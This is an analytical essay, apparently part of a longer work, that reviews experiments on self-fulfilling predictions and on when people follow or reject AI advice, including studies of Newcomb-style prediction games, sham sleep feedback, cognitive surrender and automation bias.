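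A prediction can also come true because other people act on it. Merton described white trade unionists in the United States who kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Exclusion left many Black workers with few jobs except those of strikers. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions later admitted Black workers, which Merton took as evidence that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking. Similarly, the hiring tool looked more accurate because the applicants it selected received training and a mentor.

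### A choice between two boxes

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people change their behaviour because they think an AI has predicted it. They ran four online studies with 1,305 people, and three of the studies used a real-money game based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox.

Players could take both boxes or only box B. Box A always held $1. According to the instructions, an AI had already predicted each player's choice, and box B held $3 if the prediction was "only B" and nothing if it was "both". Players didn't know what the AI had predicted or how accurate it was, but they knew the contents of box B could no longer change.

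| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $4 | $1 |

No AI actually predicted anything. In the first study, the program always entered "only B", so everyone who took both boxes received $4. For comparison, other players read that a random device, such as a picker wheel, had determined what was in box B.

| Share of players who took only box B | Random device | AI |
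|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 26% | 41% |
| Second study (601 people), no interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 45% |
| Second study, interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 42% |

Some players had a chat of eight exchanges with a bot based on GPT-4.1. The researchers had instructed it to ask about an expensive purchase, describe the player's personality and hint that it knew what the player would do next. These players were no more likely to give up the dollar than players who had only read the words "AI system".

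Combining the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimated that the AI story multiplied the odds of taking only box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The share of players who did so rose by a smaller factor than the odds. In the second study, for example, the share roughly tripled, from 15.3% to 45%, while the odds rose by a factor of 4.5, from 0.18 to 0.82.

About 43% of the players in the AI groups left box A behind, giving up $1 each. This lowers average earnings by 10.7% if the AI always predicts "only B", because $4 is available, and by 42.9% if it always predicts "both", because only $1 is available.

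Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That figure is probably too high, since 15% to 26% of participants took only box B even when a random device had filled it. The differences between the groups, 15 to 30 percentage points, are a better guide to how many people the AI story influenced.

### When does taking one box make sense?

A player can reason that box B is already either full or empty, and that taking both boxes is better because box A adds $1 in either case. This is causal reasoning, which considers only what the choice can cause.

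Evidential reasoning treats the choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. A player who is about to take only box B may think that a good predictor would have foreseen this, and that box B is therefore probably full. Suppose she believes that the AI is right with probability *p*, whichever choice she makes. Taking only box B is then worth 3*p* dollars on average. Taking both is worth the sure dollar plus $3 whenever the AI is wrong, or 1 + 3(1 − *p*), which equals 4 − 3*p*. Taking only box B is better when

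3*p* > 4 − 3*p*, or *p* > 2/3.

The break-even point depends on the prizes. If box B could hold $100 instead of $3, an accuracy of just over 50.5% would be enough.

In the second study, after choosing but before seeing the result, players estimated how often the AI would predict their choice correctly if they played 100 times. The average estimate was 62.1% without the chat and 62.9% with it, compared with about 50% for the random device. Players therefore believed the AI could predict them better than chance, although nobody had given them any evidence of this. But their average estimate was below two thirds, the accuracy at which both choices are worth the same. At 62.5%, taking only box B is worth about $1.88 and taking both is worth about $2.13, so a player with roughly the average belief should have taken both boxes by either kind of reasoning.

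The accuracy estimates of players who took only box B did not differ significantly from those of players who took both, with or without the chat. If the average had hidden a split between players who had a reason to take only box B and players who did not, the first group's estimates should have been clearly higher. For example, if half of the players had put the AI's accuracy at 50% and the other half at 75%, the average would be 62.5%, and the second half would have had a reason to take only box B.

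The estimates also cover only how likely the AI was to predict the choice players had made. Evidential reasoning also requires an estimate of how likely it would have been to predict the other choice if they had made it. Someone who thinks the AI would have predicted "only B" 90% of the time, whatever she chose, has no reason to leave box A behind.

Naito and Shirado suggest that players also differed in how firmly they expected to stick to their plans. Someone who thinks the AI has predicted her plan, but that she can still change her mind at the last moment, will take both boxes. The researchers inferred this tendency from a statistical model rather than measuring it directly. They estimated an 83% chance that it was stronger with the AI than with the random device, short of the usual 95% standard.

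Players gave different reasons for their choices. One assumed that the AI was highly accurate and decided that committing to box B was the best strategy, which is evidential reasoning. Others tried to outwit the AI by taking only box B, because they thought it would expect a cautious person to take both boxes. This was a mistake, because if the AI had predicted "both", box B would be empty and they would get nothing. Players who liked taking risks were also more likely to take only box B, as were those who scored higher on a questionnaire about their knowledge and use of AI. The questionnaire result is exploratory, but it counts against the idea that only people who know little about AI are open to this influence.

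Naito and Shirado do not consider taking only box B irrational in itself, because evidential reasoning can justify it. If an AI were right 90% of the time, people who took only box B would earn $2.70 on average, and people who took both would earn $1.30. A defender of causal reasoning would reply that each person who took only box B would have earned a dollar more by taking both. The experiment had no real predictor, so leaving box A behind could only lose money, but players didn't know that. The weaker part of these players' reasoning was the belief that an AI they knew nothing about could predict them.

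### Interviews, coupons and human experts

In the third study, 303 people read scenarios with the same structure as the game. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the reader a job, based on an AI's prediction of whether the reader will interview elsewhere. An equally attractive company then invites the reader to an interview. Declining can't change the first company's decision, so a reader who declines only loses an opportunity. In the other scenarios, a mobile phone customer is offered a free data coupon and a freelancer is offered an extra paid task.

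Without a prediction, people gave up the benefit in 10.6% of cases. This rose to 26.7% when an AI had made the prediction and 36.6% when human experts had. Human predictions therefore also change people's behaviour, and may do so more than AI predictions.

The scenarios are weaker evidence than the game because participants in them had nothing to gain or lose. Some may also have doubted that the decision was final. One declined the second interview to avoid doing anything that would "jeopardize getting an offer" from the first company. This reasoning makes sense only if the first company might still change its mind or if declining is a sign of what the AI had predicted.

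### An AI that seemed to improve

In the remaining study, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. The AI always predicted "only B" for about half of them and "both" for the others. Although these predictions never changed, the share of choices they matched across the two groups rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last.

The rise came from the players whose AI always predicted "both". Anyone in this group who took only box B got nothing and could earn $1 in the next round by taking both. By the last round, 30.6% of the group still took only box B, so the AI was right about the remaining 69.4%. Its accuracy for the other group must have been about 49%. Someone who saw only the overall figures might have thought the AI was learning to predict the players' choices.

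Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it differs from Merton's example of the anxious student because the prediction "both" emptied box B, which gave players a financial reason to do what the AI had predicted. Players' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout, so growing faith in it cannot explain the change. Outside the laboratory, if a bank charges a borrower more interest because a model predicts default, the higher payments may likewise make default more likely, whether or not the borrower knows about the prediction.

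The researchers also note that 30.6% is twice the 15.3% who took only box B with the random device, and conclude that the AI still influenced people after repeated failures. But the 15.3% comes from the second study, in which people played only once. No group played five rounds with a random device, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the AI.

### Labels for moods and heartbeats

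A statement about someone's personality or mood can affect how they describe themselves. In 1974, Delaney and Woodyard reported that reading an astrological profile shifted people's later self-descriptions. Knowing about astrology in general may have the same effect. *The effect of horoscopes on women's relationships* describes a 1994 study by van Rooij, in which people born under signs such as Aries and Leo scored as more extraverted than people born under signs such as Taurus and Cancer, as astrologers would expect. The difference appeared only among people who knew some astrology, who had probably answered the questionnaire according to what they had heard about their sign. A researcher who ignored this could conclude that star signs predict personality.

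*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports that labels on sensor readings significantly influenced what people said they felt. In the experiment, 64 people saw readings of their skin's electrical activity. The system presented the readings to one group as a measure of how "stressed" they were, to another as a measure of how "alert and engaged" they were, and to a third without any interpretation. Some people overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had access to information about their emotions that they lacked. The labels may have changed people's feelings, or only the words they used for them.

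In 2016, Costa and colleagues gave people a false, slow heartbeat through a vibrating wrist device during a simulated job interview, and these people reported less anxiety. *Increasing Heart Rate and Anxiety Level with Vibrotactile and Audio Presentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this experiment and a later one, in which a slow false heartbeat during a maths test reduced stress and improved performance, while a fast one did the opposite.

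Wang and colleagues then ran their own tests of a simulated fast heartbeat. Eight students did mental arithmetic with and without a vibration of 120 beats per minute on one wrist. The vibration raised their average heart rate from about 77 to 84 and their average anxiety score from 32 to 38. A second experiment with 12 students, which also used sound, found increases in both stressful and calm conditions. Both samples are very small, and a rapid buzzing on the wrist could be unpleasant even for someone who doesn't take it for a heartbeat.

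The evidence that slow, heartbeat-like vibrations calm people is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite one experiment in which slow vibrations did not affect anxiety ratings, and another in which they were less calming than other kinds of vibration. *Wearables in ADHD*, a research review, describes an eight-week trial with 49 young adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some wore a device whose vibrations followed their heart rate, and others wore one with fixed vibrations. Both groups became less anxious and more focused, with no significant difference between them. The benefit may have come from vibration of any kind, the expectation of help, or the passage of time.

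A false reading can even move the body in the opposite direction. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta and colleagues played people a false heartbeat before giving them electric shocks. When the false heartbeat was faster, people judged identical shocks to be more painful, but their real heart rate slowed as they waited. The sound apparently led them to expect more pain, and hearts often slow in anticipation of a threat. eLife assessed the evidence as "rather solid" but said that more participants and trials would have strengthened it.

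### Sham sleep scores

Sleep trackers give many people a daily score that they can't easily check, and researchers have tested what happens when such a score is made up. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) told 50 students that researchers could calculate how much of the previous night each student had spent in REM sleep, the stage when most vivid dreams occur. Each student watched an experimenter pretend to calculate this figure on a spreadsheet. The figure was always either 16.2%, supposedly below average, or 28.7%, supposedly above average. The students then took a demanding test in which they heard a number every 1.6 seconds and had to add it to the one before.

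Students who were told they had slept badly got 22 of the 50 sums right on average, compared with 35 for those told they had slept well. How deeply the students felt they had slept made no significant difference. The published average for their age group is 36, so being told they had slept badly seems to have lowered students' scores, while being told the opposite did not raise them above normal.

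But the experimenter knew which figure each student had received and could have unintentionally influenced the results. Draganich and Erdal therefore repeated the experiment with 114 new students, including two groups who received no figure, and had someone who did not know the hypothesis give the tests. The gap halved, from about 13 sums to six (26 against 32), but remained statistically significant. The sham figure also affected a test of naming words that begin with a given letter. It did not affect a test of matching symbols to digits, though the researchers had expected it to.

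The Conversation's *Think positively about sleep by all means* objects that nobody recorded how long the students had really slept, and that the differences were small. The first objection is fairly weak, because random assignment should spread good and bad sleepers fairly evenly between the groups. The second is hard to accept, because even the smaller difference is about 0.8 standard deviations. A better reason for caution is that the students had just heard that people with little REM sleep do worse on such tests. Knowing this, some may have tried less hard or given up sooner.

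In experiments on people with insomnia, reports about their sleep affected how they felt during the day. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, gave 22 people good or bad reports about their sleep on three mornings. The bad reports had adverse effects during the day, although estimates based on body movements showed no difference in actual sleep. *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) describes an experiment in which 63 people received a false report from a watch when they got up. By evening, those given bad reports felt 0.79 standard deviations less alert and 0.55 sleepier than those given good ones. On a computerised test of vigilance, the difference was only 0.12 and not significant. The false report therefore had a much clearer effect on how tired people felt than on how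 well they performed, whereas the students' test scores had changed considerably.

A single bad score may have little effect on people who normally sleep well. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) emailed healthy sleepers a score of either 92 or 22 out of 100, supposedly calculated from their sleep diaries. Among the 46 people with complete data, the score had no significant effect on how mentally active they were at bedtime or how well they reported sleeping over the next week. Some may not have believed they had slept so badly, and the researchers could not tell how long anyone had looked at the score. They suggest that repeated scores, like those from real trackers, might have more effect.

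A prediction can also prevent its own fulfilment, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers* (2024), workers with less healthy sleep habits slept longer after a message saying that they had slept less than their personal target. If an app had shown them a prediction of another short night, their response could have made it wrong.

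### Testing predictions that people have seen

When someone has seen a prediction, a later match with their behaviour is weak evidence that the method is valid. Suppose an app tells 200 people each morning whether their day will be stressful or calm, and decides by tossing a coin. Normally, 30% of them would report stress in the evening. Reading "stressful" raises this to 45%, and reading "calm" lowers it to 20%. On a day when the coin sends each message to 100 people, the results would look like this:

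| | Predictions hidden | Predictions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Report stress after "stressful" | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Report stress after "calm" | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Predictions that match the reports | 50% | 62.5% |

A coin flip decides each prediction, so the predictions contain no information about anyone's day. Yet when people see them, those who read "stressful" are more than twice as likely to report stress as those who read "calm".

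To measure validity, researchers therefore need to record predictions in advance and also hide them until the outcomes are known, both from the people they describe and from anyone else who might act on them, such as a manager who would give worse assignments to an employee with a low predicted score. To measure how the predictions influence people, researchers can show them to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the two halves. This also reveals self-defeating predictions, which match the outcomes less often when people see them.

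If people have already seen the predictions, the choice of outcome used to test them matters. A company that compared its sleep scores with how alert users felt in the evening could find good agreement even if the scores were made up, as they were in the 2018 insomnia experiment. Comparing them with laboratory recordings of the same night's sleep would be a better test, because a score that arrives in the morning can't change how someone has already slept.

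## When do people follow AI advice, and when should they?

Many algorithmic predictions serve as advice to a person who makes the decision, such as an investor choosing a fund or a teacher checking a grade. Following a prediction makes sense if it is likely to be more accurate than the person's own judgement, or if it adds information the person lacks. In experiments, people often give too little weight to good advice and too much to bad advice, because they have trouble telling them apart. Their stated opinion of AI also doesn't reliably predict whether they will follow its advice.

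### How researchers measure reliance

In a typical advice experiment, a person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, an AI says 140, and the person settles on 120. They have moved halfway towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had stuck to 100 and 1 if they had switched to 140.

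The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so it can't show whether agreement made the person more certain. Averages can also mislead, because a group averages 0.5 if everyone moves halfway toward the advice, but also if half the group ignores it and the other half copies it.

Moving towards the advice often makes sense even when the adviser is no better than the person. Suppose the person and the AI both have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 sweets, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The errors will partly cancel, so the average of the two estimates has a typical error of only 10/√2, or about 7. If one of them is more accurate, that one should count for more:

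best weight = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (advice error)²).

The table applies this to a person whose own typical error is 10. Its last column shows what happens if the person always uses a weight of 0.43, the average in an investment game described by Musso (2023) in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*.

| Typical error of the advice | Best weight | Final error at the best weight | Final error at a weight of 0.43 |
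|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 14.1 |

A weight of 0.43 is too low for very accurate advice and about right for advice as accurate as the person's own judgment. It is far too high for very inaccurate advice, which the person would do better to ignore. Researchers therefore can't tell from the weight alone whether someone relies on advice too much or too little. They also need to know how accurate the advice and the person are. Combining the two helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

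People usually adjust their estimates too little when they get advice from other people. A 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), reports that they typically move about a third of the way toward the adviser's estimate, when averaging the two would be more accurate. The habit persists even though good advice is now easy to get. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a new study in which people again used advice less than they could have.

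### Telling too much reliance from too little

When a question has a right answer, researchers can sort each response by whether the AI was right and whether the person followed it.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the advice | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Person rejects the advice | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

A single case of overreliance doesn't prove that someone was unreasonable. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, its user is right 70% of the time, and the user can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The user's best policy is to follow every answer, and every mistake that results will count as overreliance.

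An experiment also needs both right and wrong advice. Otherwise, someone who copies everything will look wise or foolish depending only on which kind they got. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments that Shaw and Nave released in 2026, which used both kinds. In the first, 440 people attempted seven logic puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly, always confidently.

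People working alone got about 46% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it gave correct answers and about 31% when it gave wrong ones. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its wrong answers almost as often as its correct ones (about 80% versus over 90%). Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

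Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's judgement as their own without thinking it through. Surrender can still improve results. If people behaved the same way however often the chatbot was right, they would beat their average score without it, 46, whenever it was right on more than 37.5% of the puzzles, because 0.375 × 71 + 0.625 × 31 = 46. Current chatbots are probably right much more often than that on short logic puzzles. Shaw told Dolan that using AI is not irrational and often improves judgement. The danger is that users won't notice when the AI fails.

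People who enjoy thinking hard rejected more of the AI's wrong answers, as did people who scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People with more trust in technology accepted more of them.

In another experiment with 450 people, half earned a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% in the other half. The same people got both the bonus and the feedback, so either could have caused the improvement.

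### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Long before chatbots, researchers studied whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a person's. They found that people sometimes favor the machine's advice and sometimes the person's, and they named each tendency.

In a 2015 study of "algorithm aversion", Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed participants forecasts from an algorithm, a human, both or neither, then asked them to choose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. RTÉ summarises the research as showing that people often prefer flawed human judgement, particularly after seeing an algorithm make even one mistake.

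In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called "algorithm appreciation". They asked people for numerical estimates, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and then gave everyone the same advice under different labels. People adjusted their estimates more towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than the public did, which made them less accurate.

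These findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's mostly saw only a label saying where the advice came from. Choosing one forecaster for all future cases is also a bigger commitment than moving one estimate partway toward the advice.

Later reviews have looked for the conditions that favour each response. In a 2025 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Qin and colleagues concluded that two beliefs matter most. People prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual. If either belief is missing, they tend to prefer a human. This would explain why someone might welcome an algorithm's sales forecast but want a doctor to choose their treatment. It also implies that better AI won't persuade everyone to prefer it, because a person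 can accept that a system is extremely capable and still want somebody to consider their particular case.

According to MIT Sloan, when researchers ran experiments describing a human and an AI adviser as about equally competent, most people preferred the human and would pay more for one. The preference reversed when clients would have to reveal something embarrassing, apparently because they feared a human would judge them.

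Another meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates people who only evaluate advice from people who have to decide whether to follow it. Human advice had a strong advantage only among those who had to decide. However, several recent investment experiments found that people with their own money at stake don't discount an AI's recommendations, which suggests that the pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

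People's experience with advisers can also mislead them when mistakes differ in size. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments with 1,351 people who earned money for good choices. In the first, experienced participants tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even if it was worse on average. For example, one adviser might earn a client £1 more than another in nine cases out of ten but £20 less in the tenth, an average of £1.10 less per case.

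### Preferring a human but following the AI

In three experiments published in 2026, the British psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes compared people's preferences with their behaviour. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026) reports that more than 1,250 people took part and could gain or lose real money. Participants first said whether they preferred a human or an AI adviser, and most chose the human. They then studied an investment, provisionally decided how much to put in, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and made a final decision.

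In all three experiments, the AI's advice influenced people about as much as the human's. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less. Musso and Kappes think people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular piece of advice seems useful.

An earlier poster by Musso gives more detail on two experiments, probably the first two of the three. In one, 138 people played 32 rounds, and in the other, 578 people played 26. The average preference in the smaller experiment was about 57, slightly on the human side of a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). Most of the evidence concerns mild preferences, which had little effect once people saw the advice, but people with strong preferences did give more weight to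 the kind of adviser they preferred. What people said they intended to do with the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference for a human or AI adviser did.

Musso and Kappes measured how far people moved but did not test whether the advice was profitable, so their results can't show whether people moved too far.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even wider gap between choice and behaviour. In three experiments, 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when people could choose an adviser, most picked the professional. The preference for ChatGPT's advice weakened when people saw interim results, which distracted them from the quality of the recommendations.

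Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

A preference can still affect decisions by determining whom people ask. In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned the adviser. A person who would have followed an AI's sensible advice on savings doesn't benefit if she never opens the app, though she would also avoid any bad advice it gave.

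University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) found that 3,600 Americans preferred human analysts' predictions about the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to AI's. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to its forecasts than others did. A forecast of a share index gives people little to judge besides its source, whereas a recommendation usually comes with reasons. That may be why the label mattered more here than in studies of recommendations that found AI and people equally persuasive, though nobody has compared forecasts and recommendations directly.

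Emotional ties to the adviser also affect whether people follow advice. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes an experiment in which people changed an investment more often on their romantic partner's advice than on an AI's. The difference depended more on emotional trust than on belief in the adviser's competence. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, concludes that involving a human alongside the AI helped largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing. Involving a human may therefore make people more willing to accept an AI's advice without improving the advice.

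### Persuasion towards the right fund and the wrong one

People respond to the arguments in conversational advice as well as to its source. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot raised the share who chose the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. If the effects were exactly 20 and 30 points, a chatbot would have to promote the better fund 60% of the time to leave the average investor no worse off.

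Human advisers, who were paid for persuading people, also steered choices but were significantly less effective than the chatbot. Some participants were warned that they were dealing with a "bank AI" and that the bank could profit from their choice. This warning did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence (University of Bayreuth, 2026). People may have thought the arguments were good regardless of who benefited, or forgotten the warning during the conversation.

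Choosing between the funds was a simple test because one was plainly better, so a careful reader could have ignored the chatbot. Most real investments involve a trade-off between risk and return, which makes bad advice harder to recognise. But people often have more time for a real investment and can ask someone else.

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2026; first released in 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which students were asked to detect news written by AI. The students relied more on ChatGPT than on other students, and their performance improved when they relied on high-quality advice, whatever its source.

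### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who isn't sure of an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. In four experiments, some participants could ask an AI for advice on each question, and in the fifth the advice appeared automatically.

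Marcoccia and colleagues designed the study so that the advice was almost always wrong. They asked about details that hardly anyone describes in writing, and chose a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that made up answers. For example, it gave a Fiat 500 as the car of a character who drives a Toyota Aygo. Because the advice was bad, the fall in "I don't know" answers measures deference, whereas with good advice it could have meant that people had learned something.

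The table shows the share of questions people declined and the share they got right. Declined questions include blanks, random typing and "I don't know".

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, no payment for accuracy | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b, no payment | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
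| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice), no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice), payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the third experiment, people without AI or payment answered 68% of the questions and got 28% of all the questions right, so about 41% of their answers were correct. Those with AI answered 98% and got 11% right, so about 11% of their answers were correct. Since they answered more questions but got fewer right, the AI must have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to answer questions they would have skipped.

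But people with AI were more confident. In the second experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, the average rating was 29.6 for those without AI and 75.9 for those with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, since people in this experiment declined fewer questions even without AI.

The size of the fall in accuracy is weak evidence about AI in general. Marcoccia and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the questions. All three got the Toyota question wrong but were often right on the others, so people who had used such models would have had some reason to expect a correct answer. It is also unknown whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually right. With such advice, answering more questions would be an improvement.

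### Does money make people more careful?

In the last three of these experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents, so it is better than declining only when *p* is above 50%.

People with AI answered in line with how confident they felt. If they had had a 73.5% chance of being right, each answer would have earned them almost 5 cents on average, but they were right only 17% of the time. People without AI also seem to have answered too often, since their average confidence was 37.7 and they declined only 21% of the questions. This comparison is rough because people may not treat a confidence scale as a probability scale.

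In the third experiment, the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question. People without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, a loss of about 36 cents. The usual pay for taking part was only 30 pence.

Payment made people somewhat more careful with the AI. In that experiment, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without payment. They also declined to answer more often and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect on declining when people had AI, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments. Payment raised the share of declined questions by about six percentage points with AI and nine without it. The bigger problem was that people with AI declined almost no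 questions when they weren't paid.

Shaw and Nave's participants also became more careful when they had a bonus and feedback, but they still accepted a lot of wrong advice. Both teams used small sums, so larger ones might have a stronger effect. But money gives people a reason to check an answer, not a way to check it. Someone who has never seen the film can only guess whether the AI is right, search elsewhere or decline.

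### When advice makes people less sure

AI advice doesn't always raise confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a study, published in August 2026, in which Soleimanof and Neufeld had 440 people play a money-sharing game. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much to give another player, predicted how much that player had given them, and rated their confidence. They then saw what they believed was an AI's estimate and made a final prediction. The researchers had made up the estimate, setting it above or below the participant's own.

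People were less confident after seeing the estimate, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. Advice can therefore affect people's confidence in their answer even when they don't change it and their weight of advice is zero. But everyone received advice, so some of the drop might have occurred without it, simply because people rated their confidence twice.

The money game differed from the film experiments in a way that may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the money game, people had committed themselves to a prediction before the AI disagreed. Many people facing a question about a turtle's colour had no answer of their own, so the AI's advice gave them one. Agreement can also raise confidence, even when it carries no information. Lab Manager's *Study shows people place too much trust in AI* describes a 2024 study in which robots responded at random to people's choices.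 When a robot agreed, people almost always kept their choice and felt significantly more certain of it. When it disagreed, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, and their final ones only about 50%.

Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at how well each person's confidence matched their accuracy. Among people for whom the two matched well, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Among people for whom they matched poorly, confident and unconfident people differed less in how often they took the advice. Taking advice mainly when unconfident is sensible if the source's record is unknown, because people then keep the judgements most likely to be right, but it works only for people who can tell which judgements those are.

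### Automation bias and selective adherence

Researchers studied overreliance on automated systems long before chatbots existed. They use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking for themselves. It can lead to errors of commission, such as following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, such as missing a fault because no alarm sounded. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their accuracy.

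Expertise with technology may offer little protection against following bad AI advice. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that when teachers saw harsh grades from an AI, the least likely to challenge them were younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those who described themselves as confident with technology. Even if these teachers knew more about what AI does well, that would not justify accepting an unfair grade.

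In an experiment described in Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, people had to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Those with more positive attitudes to AI did worse with guidance from an AI, but not with guidance from humans. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in technology accepted more wrong answers. Musso and Kappes, by contrast, found that low trust did not make people less receptive to investment advice. Attitudes may matter more when people can check an answer, because trust then affects whether they do. People judging an investment with an uncertain return have less to check. This could explain the difference, but the experiments also varied in their tasks and in how they measured attitudes.

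People may also follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence in a 2023 paper on public sector decisions. In one of their experiments, Dutch participants were more likely to follow a prediction about an employee when it fitted a stereotype about the employee's ethnic group. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. They also did not find automation bias, which would have led people to defer to the algorithm more than to the expert.

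Selective adherence is a form of confirmation bias and requires a different test from automation bias. To detect automation bias, researchers can compare how often people accept wrong advice from a machine with how often they accept the same advice from another source, or make the same error without advice. To detect selective adherence, they have to vary whether equally good advice agrees with people's prior views. Someone who follows 70% of a system's recommendations might be treating them all alike, or might be accepting nearly all the ones that agree with their views and few of the others.

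Selective adherence can make decisions unfair even when the tool treats everyone equally. Suppose a tool warns against 10 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, and is equally accurate for both. A manager who distrusts one group acts on nine of the ten warnings about that group, but on only five of the ten about the other. She rejects almost twice as many people from the group she distrusts, and can truthfully say that the tool warned against every one of them. Someone who audited only the tool would find no bias, because the difference comes from which warnings she ignores.

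## What helps people judge how accurate a prediction is?

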